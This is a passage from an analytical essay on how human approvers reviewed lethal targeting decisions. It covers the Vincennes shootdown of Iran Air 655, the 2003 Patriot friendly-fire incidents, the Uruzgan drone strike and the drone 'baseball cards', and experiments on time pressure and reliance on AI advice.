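The Americans who approved the Minab target could choose when to attack. On 3 July 1988, Captain Rogers of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, had to decide whether to fire before an approaching aircraft reached his ship. He decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. The cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was on a routine trip to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board.

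The ship's computers recorded the flight second by second, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew had reported aloud. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments from two higher-ranking officers. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly, and the people around the captain, not the software, made the case for firing.

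### Seven minutes

When Flight 655 took off, Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. One of its guns then jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, the room where the crew followed the battle. Rogers, who also controlled two other warships, thought the boats were the most immediate danger and kept his display on them.

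The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with Iran's military, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The table gives times in Greenwich time and distances in nautical miles (one nautical mile is about 1.85 kilometres).

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
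| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | A supervisor reports a military radio code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Rogers lets the aircraft pass 20 miles while the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in the minute, an operator starts reporting a descent |
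| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Five seconds into the minute, Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He couldn't wait much longer, because his missiles were less likely to stop an attacker inside about 10 miles. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

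### The altitude on the small screen

Flight 655 climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it, and Aegis showed this throughout. But the four large screens in front of Captain Rogers and his senior officers couldn't display altitude in real time. To see it, an officer had to select the aircraft and read a number off a small text display on a console. Rogers didn't normally use his text display, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it.

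He relied instead on an experienced officer beside him to follow the air threat. An operator called out, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and the officer passed this on as fact. Crist wrote that a quick look at the officer's own console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The officer told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

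Crist makes the check sound slightly easier than it was. One look would have given the officer the aircraft's altitude, but to see that it was climbing he needed to remember an earlier reading or look twice. He still had time, because two looks take a few seconds and about 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Rogers was relying on him for an accurate assessment, but Crist found that the officer made no attempt to confirm the reports himself. Fogarty thought the officer's other duties, which included radio reports to the task force, had made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently.

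The workload also showed in how people used their controls. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar to guide the missiles. The request couldn't go through because an inexperienced officer hadn't finished authorising it. When the system told the officer to select a weapon, he kept pressing the wrong buttons.

The report of an F-14 came from a different display problem. Aircraft answer a radio query with a code, and Flight 655 sent only a general one that any aircraft can use. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his equipment stayed set to receive replies from near the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had moved away. Department of Defense investigators concluded that he had probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Someone then added "F-14" to the airliner's symbol on the large screen, where everyone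 could see it. The screen did not show that the airliner was climbing.

### Why someone reported a descent

Fogarty's team never fully explained the reports of a descent. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also thought the operator might have confused range with altitude, or others might have mistaken the falling ranges he reported for altitudes.

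The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a simpler explanation. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, but the system then adopted 4131, the number used by the nearby USS Sides. According to this account, Rogers asked about 4474 after the computer had reassigned it to a distant US Navy jet, and someone correctly told him that 4474 was descending at 450 knots.

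Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. At 06:52 an operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 knots, though its recorded speed before the launch never exceeded about 385. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up caused by two aircraft carrying the number 4131 at once, but asking about an old number is a different mistake. The speeds could still match by chance, and the timeline doesn't record Rogers asking the question.

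### Counter-evidence the ship already had

The crew had other evidence that the aircraft might be civilian. It was inside a commercial air corridor 20 miles wide, though more than three miles from the centre line. When the aircraft first appeared, the supervisor checked an airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

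The captain of Sides also saw the aircraft climbing and decided it was no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed Vincennes had better information, so he didn't pass on his view.

Rogers had sought a second approval from the commander of the American task force in the Gulf, who agreed to the attack but told him to warn the aircraft first. The commander had no usable live data link, so he couldn't check the identification and relied on the same mistaken report.

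Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since an attacker can also climb, use a civilian code or hide in an air corridor. He thought the captain had to treat the aircraft as hostile "until proved otherwise". Neither he nor Fogarty found anyone on the ship culpable.

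Without the F-14 code and the descent, Rogers had little evidence that the aircraft was a fighter rather than an airliner. An airliner leaving a shared airport late could also fly towards the ship, and Fogarty thought its pilots were probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency. Crowe is right that a climb doesn't prove an aircraft harmless, but Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Fogarty also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system.

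### A display with evidence for and against

Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted the Navy to look into marking aircraft as ascending or descending. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

The Navy also started a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes early tests in which experienced officers repeated several of the errors made aboard the Vincennes. They mixed up similar track numbers, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and stuck to their first judgement of a threat whatever they learned later. Interviews and observation of such officers suggested that they mostly match a situation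 to one they already know. In an earlier analysis, this matching accounted for 87 per cent of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation, while building an explanation from the evidence accounted for 12 per cent.

The program built an extra display for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who helps the captain run the battle. The first version of the display had six parts.

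| Part | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | The aircraft's current height, speed, course and range, clearly labelled |
| Track history | A graph of its path, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's |
| Response manager | The steps the rules required, and the earliest and latest useful time for each |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a reading of the aircraft's intent, and the assumptions behind it |
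| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares showing how well it fitted a typical threat or non-threat |
| Priority list and alerts | All the aircraft and ships that needed attention, most urgent first |

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that the first three parts were for quick decisions about whether to shoot. The designers put these in the top half of the screen and the more detailed parts below. They also kept the raw data available, because officers in earlier studies had wanted to see it before deciding to fire. This is staged disclosure with counter-evidence included in the summary.

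The "basis for assessment" panel was the most unusual part. It could list the evidence that an aircraft was a threat in one column, the contrary evidence in a second, and what the officer would have to assume for the threat to be real, such as that the aircraft carried a weapon, in a third. If there was time, the officer could then send a friendly aircraft to look. The panel could also show the same three columns for the idea that the aircraft was harmless.

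For Flight 655, the display might have listed the shared airport, the direct course and the unanswered warnings as evidence of a threat. It would have listed the climb and the air corridor as evidence against one. It would also have listed the assumption that the pilot had heard the warnings, since nobody on the ship knew whether he had. Rogers would have needed only a few seconds to read the word "climbing", and he wouldn't have had to suspect a mistake first.

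### The test with eight Navy teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight teams of experienced officers in a simulated combat information centre. Each team played four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays and two with the new display added. The researchers varied the order across the 32 runs. The scenarios had many aircraft and ships, little time and several contacts whose intentions were unclear.

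At set moments, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new display named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the danger may have been obvious. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. The display made no difference to how often teams warned aircraft or aimed fire-control radar at them.

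Teams talked less when they had the display, mainly because they didn't need to ask each other for sensor data. They also had to clear up confusion about speed or altitude less often. Officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

These results suggest that the display helped officers keep track of a crowded scene, but they don't establish that it would have prevented the shootdown of Flight 655. The researchers didn't report how many harmless aircraft the teams shot at, and teams that defend against more threats may not be better at holding fire on harmless aircraft. The sample was also small, at eight teams, and the people who ran the test had helped design the display.

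The experiment also didn't test each part separately, so it is unknown how much the for-and-against panel contributed. Officers rated the panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. But they looked most often at the top half of the screen, and they found the panel most helpful when the evidence conflicted and they had time to study it, whereas Rogers had conflicting evidence and very little time.

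### What happened to the display

The researchers dropped the coloured squares, which officers disliked and didn't use as intended. Their second version had a map and a small arrow that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe had suggested something similar in 1988. In 1996, Morrison and colleagues wrote that officers with conventional systems still had to infer the altitude trend themselves.

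In *A benchmark usability study*, Schmorrow (1998) tested the second version of the system. Users liked it, but it missed its targets for ease of use and for successful completion of 90 per cent of tasks. Users rated six parts of the screen, but not the for-and-against panel.

Schmorrow reported that the Navy planned a formal test on a ship in 1999. Johnston, Paris and Smith wrote in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that the last phase of the program was to study the display in combination with training. These papers all describe a prototype, and none shows that the Navy put the for-and-against panel into service.

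### Patriot batteries in 2003

Missile defence leaves even less time. A missile 30 kilometres away that approaches at 1,500 metres a second arrives in 20 seconds. The designers of the Patriot, an American air defence system, therefore automated most of its operation. When an engagement runs automatically, a person can only stop it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report for the think tank CNAS, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

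The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. It found that crews operated Patriot in a "largely automatic" way and that the Army had trained them to trust the software. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft also worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars and headquarters were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone".

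Automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and probably destroyed every one. Its two mistaken shootdowns made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable, although they amounted to only about one in every 20,500 flights.

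An operator who approved all 11 would have been right nine times, and one who refused them all would have saved both aircraft but let nine missiles through. To do better, the operator needed information that distinguished the aircraft from the missiles. A better summary could have shown that information only if the battery had received it. Reading faster does not help an operator catch the software's mistaken classification if that classification is the only evidence on the screen.

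Training had also left operators less able to question the software. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

### Deciding before the alarm

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. That makes sense for a slow or doubtful target, when a person has time to ask another unit. With 20 seconds left, an operator can meaningfully refuse only by recognising a fact he already knows should stop the launch, such as a friendly aircraft's position. A short summary can show that fact, but somebody has to decide beforehand that it matters and make sure the battery receives it.

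Commanders had already given crews standing guidance to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so Flight 655 was under suspicion on Vincennes before anyone mentioned an F-14. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report, because the aircraft would have kept the hostile label. If so, whoever wrote the guidance influenced the outcome as much as the operator who reported a descent. When time ran out, the default determined the outcome, as it did with the unfinished checks in Xinjiang. After the shootdown, Crist ordered the guidance corrected.

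Fogarty also recommended that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, since a ship's crew would probably not see an aircraft at that height as a threat. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for aircraft returning from missions. Such a corridor could protect a pilot even when the software mistakes the plane for a missile, but only if the battery checks the plane's position separately and holds fire on anything inside the corridor.

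An enemy could learn the route and use it too. Planners can weigh that risk over days, change the route and ask pilots and Patriot crews for objections. An operator with 20 seconds can't do any of that and will usually have to follow the rule the planners chose.

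## US drone strikes approved on short summaries

A Patriot operator may have 20 seconds to stop a launch. The American officer who approved an airstrike in Uruzgan, a province of Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010 had almost four hours, and President Barack Obama had weeks to decide whether the military could kill someone in Yemen or Somalia. Yet both depended on a few lines from other people. The recommendations came from a drone crew and video analysts in Uruzgan and from intelligence staff in Obama's case, not from software. So neither time pressure nor trust in a machine can fully explain a weak review.

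### The convoy in Uruzgan

An American Special Forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod before dawn to look for a Taliban bomb factory. They found the village deserted, and intercepted radio calls suggested that fighters were gathering to attack them. A few miles north, the crew of a gunship spotted three vehicles driving towards the village. A Predator drone followed the vehicles until two helicopters destroyed them at 8.46 a.m.

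The passengers were civilians. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. According to *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), village elders identified 23 dead, while the military's investigators counted 15 or 16.

The ground commander who approved the strike couldn't see the vehicles. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes the first links in the chain that supplied him with information, and the military's records supply the rest:

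1. Analysts in Florida watched the drone's video and typed what they saw.
2. A colleague, called a screener, sent their conclusions by chat to the drone crew in Nevada.
3. The crew's intelligence coordinator read the messages aloud.
4. The pilot radioed an air controller on the ground in Afghanistan.
5. The controller told the commander beside him.

### How two children became one adolescent

*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official record of the radio and cockpit talk, which the Los Angeles Times obtained through a freedom of information request. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, matches that talk with the analysts' chat messages and the investigators' interviews. The crew's usual term for the passengers was "MAM", which means "military-age male".

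| Afghan time | Analysts' chat message | What the pilot radioed |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36 | At least one child near an SUV | Nothing yet |
| 05:38 | Two children at the red SUV | A "possible rifle" and "two possible children" |
| 05:40 | A man helped a child into the SUV | "Potential use of human shields", a minute later |
| 07:38 | A new count of the passengers | 21 MAMs, no females, "two possible children" |
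| Soon after | Agreement on "adolescents", then only one | "Early teens", then "only one adolescent" |

The crew noticed the first message. The camera operator swore and asked where the child was. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not rifles, and asked why they hadn't said "possible child".

Two minutes later the pilot himself added the word "possible" to the report of children. The analysts had called the rifle "possible" but had reported the children without any qualifier. Because the pilot called both "possible", the controller couldn't know that the analysts sounded surer about the children than about the rifle.

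The pilot told Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, that the crew said "possible" when they weren't sure of something an analyst had reported. Their doubt may have been honest, since none of them had seen a child. But the controller needed to hear that the analysts had seen two children and the crew had not. A sergeant later insisted that all the reports of children before the strike had been "possible", though none of the messages he read out to investigators contained the word.

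The crew reported "human shields" after seeing what they took for a scuffle in the back of the pickup truck, without checking with the analysts. The phrase indicated that innocent people might be on board, but it also implied that the others were Taliban.

At 07:38 the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about 12 years old. The controller said he would tell the ground commander, and added that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous". The pilot's report hadn't mentioned an armed child. Holder points out that the descriptions changed in those two minutes even though nothing on the ground did.

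The commander told McHale that some Afghan forces working with him had fighters as young as 12, so a child's age alone might not have changed his mind. But children in a convoy also suggest that it may not be a fighting force, and Holder found nobody in the transcript who raised that possibility.

The transcript covers only what the drone crew heard, so it doesn't include what the controller then told the commander. McHale concluded that the crew had led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The same newspaper's *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* instead reported that the pilot and the Army captain who called in the strike both disregarded the warnings. Both accounts could be partly true if the commander heard only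 "one adolescent".

Even hearing the analysts' reports word for word would have misled him in places. The analysts counted no women, but there were women in the vehicles. They also agreed with the crew about two weapons, but nobody found any afterwards.

### The objections that never reached the commander

Another of the analysts' conclusions never reached the controller. At about 07:00 the vehicles turned west, and the crew and the controller began to discuss whether they were "flanking" (circling round to attack from the side). The screener told the crew by chat that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were "too far away from blue forces [friendly troops] to be flanking". The coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell, and the pilot did not pass on the screener's view.

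McHale blamed the crew for not relaying assessments that "could have prevented the strike". This assessment fits that description better than the reports of children, which did get through in a weaker form. The pilot thought the cautious choice was the one that kept American troops safe, so he didn't want to tell them too early that a threat had gone.

Officers at the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar could watch the same video but added little during the night. The officer on duty usually monitored eight to ten operations at once and had been in the post for three weeks. At 05:36, the same minute as the first message about a child, his log recorded 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons". It had no new entry for the next two hours.

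The day shift did better. The captain who took over thought the vehicles were probably hostile but wasn't sure when the rules would allow an airstrike, so he fetched the military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who arrived shortly after 08:00. Cowan read the chat printouts on his way in, watched the video and asked how far the vehicles were from the American team, which a colleague measured as 12.8 kilometres. Cowan advised that there weren't enough grounds for an airstrike. He also gave the reports of children more weight than the drone crew had, reasoning that anyone who looked like a child in such poor video must be fairly young.

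He reached this view within about half an hour, after others had watched for more than three hours. He had the analysts' own messages, and he asked a question that could lead to refusal. His reasoning wasn't entirely clear, because he also told investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times".

His commanding officer decided to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles instead, but nobody told the ground commander in time. The ground commander probably had his satellite link switched off to save the batteries, so headquarters would have had to send a chat message to the pilot in Nevada, who could radio the controller and ask for the commander to turn on his phone. The commander had heard that fighters were gathering to the south and that women and children were leaving nearby villages. He cleared the helicopters to fire, believing the convoy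 could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, though one helicopter pilot put it at about three hours.

He said he had reported his plan to Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30, but the day captain said headquarters would have stopped the strike if it had known. Investigators couldn't settle the matter because, for the hours before the strike, they had transcripts of his reports only up to 06:50.

Seeing the raw video didn't correct the mistake either. A colonel at another headquarters watched it and pressed Kandahar to attack because he thought the vehicles were getting closer to Khod. He hadn't looked at a map, and he had missed the symbol on the video that showed the vehicles' direction.

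### Whether the crew had too much to read

Air Force and Army officials later named information overload as an underlying cause of the deaths. Shanker and Richtel (2011), in *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly*, reported that the crew had to watch the video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges. A senior officer told Shanker and Richtel that the deaths could have been avoided "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately". An analyst at a base in Virginia described following up to 30 chats, with a phone at one ear and a pilot's voice in the other.

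Overload may explain why nobody went back to the early messages and put them together, but it doesn't explain the crew's first response, since they noticed the report of a child at once and argued about it. The crew also had quiet stretches, including more than half an hour when the vehicles stood still for repairs. The analysts' unit had doubled the staff at every position that night, but the analysts' findings still had to go through one chat window and one pilot.

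Holder offers a better explanation. Before the drone arrived, the controller had already called the vehicles "bad" and said the team would have to work on getting "enough to engage". The crew's job was to find weapons. When the crew couldn't see any, the pilot suggested that the men had hidden weapons under their clothes. A crew searching this way might only have found more suspicious details in another four hours. Holder cautions that this is a single case and that no comparable records exist to show how common the pattern is.

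McHale praised the ground commander for letting the situation develop, but wrote that "the time bought by that patience was wasted". He blamed the crew's inaccurate reporting and the headquarters' failure to analyse the information they had.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, he also approved training based on case studies, standard terms for use under stress, and a travelling team to assess and train command posts. He asked the Air Force for new guidance on using drones. McHale wanted to ban the term "military-age male" because it implied hostility. McChrystal agreed, but the journalist Nick Turse found people still using it in 2013. Army guidance also warned against words like "flanking".

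Better vocabulary would have helped in Uruzgan, where the words "adolescent" and "flanking" contributed heavily to the mistaken attack. But the announced changes didn't include a direct line from the analysts to the ground commander, so a pilot who disagreed with the analysts could still soften or omit their reports.

### What was on a baseball card

The president's approvals were much slower and involved more people. In 2015 The Intercept published a leaked Pentagon study of the 2011 and 2012 campaign in Yemen and Somalia by Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the military's most secret units. Staff built the case against a person and summarised it on a "baseball card", named after the collectable cards with a player's picture and statistics.

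Cora Currier, a reporter at The Intercept, told Democracy Now! (2015) that the card held "all the intelligence on the target" and came in a package with an outline of how the military might go after them. The same broadcast described phone and SIM card numbers as an important part of it. The card can't have held everything, because the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the leak describes it as a portrait "in a condensed format". Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail* includes a mock-up and calls the card one of the last documents the president or his designee would probably see before adding a name to the list.

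The card went from the JSOC task force to the regional military command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary. Senior national security officials and their deputies then examined it before it reached Obama. He took an average of 58 days to approve a target, according to The Week's *The 5 biggest takeaways from leaked documents about America's drone war*, and the military then had 60 days to strike.

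The 58 days are elapsed time, and nobody has published how long Obama spent reading each card. He could have spent a long time on each. At the end of June 2012 there were 16 approved targets in Yemen and four in Somalia. Even if all 20 had come up within 60 days, an hour on each would have averaged 20 minutes a day.

Obama approved people as targets rather than individual strikes. Mother Jones (2015) points out that he therefore didn't know the specific risk to civilians. He could refuse because the case against a target was weak, but not because of who would be in the car with the target. The regional command, the American ambassador and the CIA's station chief decided on each strike, and the government of the country where it would happen was also supposed to agree. A slide from the study gives the rule as "One Disagrees = STOP". The White House reportedly took more control of individual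 strikes in Yemen later in 2013.

### The officials' defence

Officials and former officers described this as a careful system. Mark McCurley, a former drone pilot who had worked on operations in Yemen, told The Intercept that "humans along the whole link" monitored a strike from start to finish. Obama said in 2012 that he was ultimately responsible for the process. White House guidelines released in May 2013 also required "near certainty" that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. A spokesperson said in 2015 that those guidelines were still in force.

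A commentary in Lawfare argued that the leaked slides supported the defence. The slides' writers saw the long approval process as an obstacle to their work, so they had no reason to exaggerate how demanding it was. They complained that justifying and maintaining an approval took significant intelligence.

That is good evidence that many people looked at each case, but it doesn't show how much they could check. If they all read the same card, later reviewers knew little more than the first. The ambassador and the station chief may have been more useful, because they could have had their own sources in the country.

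The study also says that a strike required near certainty that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence, with "no contradictory intelligence", so one contradiction should have been enough to stop it. But approvers can apply that rule only to contradictions they know about. The analyst's note about the Minab school never reached the commanders in that case.

Identifying targets was a known weakness, which the study called "critical" given the limits of the technology and the shortage of aircraft. The military relied heavily on intercepted communications, many of which came from foreign governments that might have had their own reasons for wanting someone dead. In September 2012, a strike in Yemen killed 12 civilians, including three children and a pregnant woman, and no alleged militants. The United States never explained the strike, so we don't know whether a baseball card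 was used or what was on it.

The 60-day window also allowed strikes based on old information. If analysts finished a card at the start of the 58 days and nobody updated it, a strike on the last permitted day would rely on information 118 days old. When the window closed, analysts had to rebuild the case from the beginning, which a former senior special operations officer said could create pressure to strike before the approval expired. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that a threat which lasts for 60 days is hard to call imminent. The expiry date was still a useful safeguard, because without one an old approval might never be reviewed.

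### What the summary has to keep

A summary must include any facts that could make the approver refuse. The table lists the facts of this kind that mattered in Uruzgan and suggested equivalents for a baseball card.

| Fact to keep | In Uruzgan | On a baseball card |
|---|---|---|
| The observer's own words | Two children, with no "possible" | What the source said or the intercept contained |
| Who supplied it | Analysts in Florida, not the crew | Any foreign government behind it |
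| Disagreement | The crew had seen no children, and the screener thought the convoy was leaving | Any agency that doubts the identification |
| What nobody has confirmed | A link between the vehicles and the Taliban radio calls | Whether the target still uses the phone |
| Time and place | 12.8 km away and heading west | The date of the last sighting |
| A less violent option | Stop and search the vehicles | Whether anyone could capture the target |

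The approver should also see who is likely to be near the target when the strike happens. A card written weeks earlier can't include that information, so someone has to add it on the day and be able to call off the attack.

Once headquarters had settled on a search, someone could have told the ground commander in less than ten seconds: "Analysts saw two children. They think the vehicles are leaving. The vehicles are 12.8 kilometres away. We can stop and search them." Like the Navy's panel of evidence for and against a threat, this message would have shown him the reasons to wait. He might still have attacked, because he expected the Taliban to surround his team. But he would have known that the vehicles were too far away to reach him in a few minutes, and that he had time to switch on his phone.

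## Experiments on time pressure, explanations and summaries

Researchers can't test whether a ten-second message would have stopped the strike in Uruzgan, but they can test similar messages on volunteers. Unlike the inquiries in the earlier cases, these experiments let researchers decide in advance when a machine's advice will be wrong and count how often people accept it. Most of the volunteers are students, doctors or people recruited online, and nobody gets hurt if they choose badly.

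### Following the machine under a deadline

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each puzzle listed the alien's symptoms and a set of rules, so anyone who took the time could work out the best medicine. An AI adviser recommended the best medicine in about 60 per cent of puzzles, a weaker one that still worked in 20 per cent, and a wrong one in the rest. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had an on-screen clock with a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle.

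Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without time pressure and then with it. A weaker medicine scores half a point, and "poor advice" means a weaker or wrong recommendation.

| When the advice appeared | Seconds per puzzle | Score | Poor advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86, 44 | 66%, 51% | None given |
| With the puzzle | 76, 41 | 77%, 74% | 41%, 59% |
| After a first answer | 79, 55 | 79%, 76% | 36%, 44% |

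People who saw the advice with the puzzle accepted far more poor advice under time pressure. But their scores hardly fell, while people without an adviser scored 15 points lower. Copying an adviser that is usually right is a sensible way to save time when time is short, and it does harm only when the adviser is wrong.

In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. The increase from 51 to 56 per cent was small enough that it could have been due to chance. People who had worked with the clock kept working quickly out of habit after it was removed, which probably hid some of its effect.

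Specialists also rely more on a machine when time is short. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

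The number of serious mistakes didn't rise under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which a specialist had first put an image on the correct side of a clinical threshold and then followed the AI to the wrong side. There were 19 in 280 judgements (about 7 per cent) both with the countdown and without it. The mistakes made under the countdown were larger, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth compared with 19 without it. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive, and some specialists might have changed their estimates after two weeks even without an AI.

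*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar pattern for people using facial recognition software. They followed the software most, and benefited from it most, when they had the least time. They didn't accept significantly more of its errors under time pressure, but the software made so few that the experiment could easily have missed an increase.

Tatasciore and Loft found clearer harm from time pressure in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and they used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

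A deadline seems to make people rely more on a machine. There is weaker evidence that they accept more of its bad advice, and whether they do probably depends on how easily they could have spotted it with more time.

### Time before the advice and time after it

An officer can use extra time to think before seeing a recommendation or to check it afterwards. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier experiments whose findings on extra time seem to conflict. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues asked people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to give up their own answer and accept the AI's.

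In both experiments, people in a hurry stayed close to whichever answer came first. The results from the alien puzzles fit this pattern. Time pressure raised acceptance of poor advice by 18 points when the advice came with the puzzle, and by 8 when it came after a first answer. Time pressure therefore favours approval if an approver's screen opens with "strike recommended, 87 out of 100". If the officer sees the evidence first and forms a view, time pressure makes the officer more likely to keep it, whether it is right or wrong.

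Advice can also come too late to affect a decision. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 timed cases of injured children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In one of the three versions, an AI recommendation appeared at the end of the spoken case report. In 134 of 408 decisions, the clinician answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

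Wrong recommendations did little harm in this arrangement. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and finished with a wrong answer in 34 of them. But they had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the recommendation in 26 of those 34, and they switched from right to wrong in only two. Correct recommendations led clinicians to switch from wrong to right in only 15 of 203 cases. A late recommendation is less likely to mislead people, partly because it is less likely to affect them at all.

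### When more information helps

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested whether people catch more of a machine's mistakes when they can see how it works. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its prediction.

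The test included a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. People who could see the formula were worse at correcting that mistake. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause, since the formula gave people numbers to study when they needed to notice the bathrooms. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference.

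Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five experiments, 731 people tried to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Hard mazes took a lot of effort to solve from scratch, but when the AI drew its proposed route, people could quickly see whether it ran into a wall, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. The drawing made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves, and explanations that took more effort to check helped less.

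The two results are compatible because the drawn route made the answer easier to check and the formula didn't. Someone looking at the apartment formula could confirm that the model had multiplied correctly and still miss that a tiny apartment had three bathrooms. In the warehouse example, a page on how the program calculated its score of 87 would be like the formula, while a recent photograph showing the word "bakery" above the door would be like the drawn route, because the officer could compare it with the claim in a second or two.

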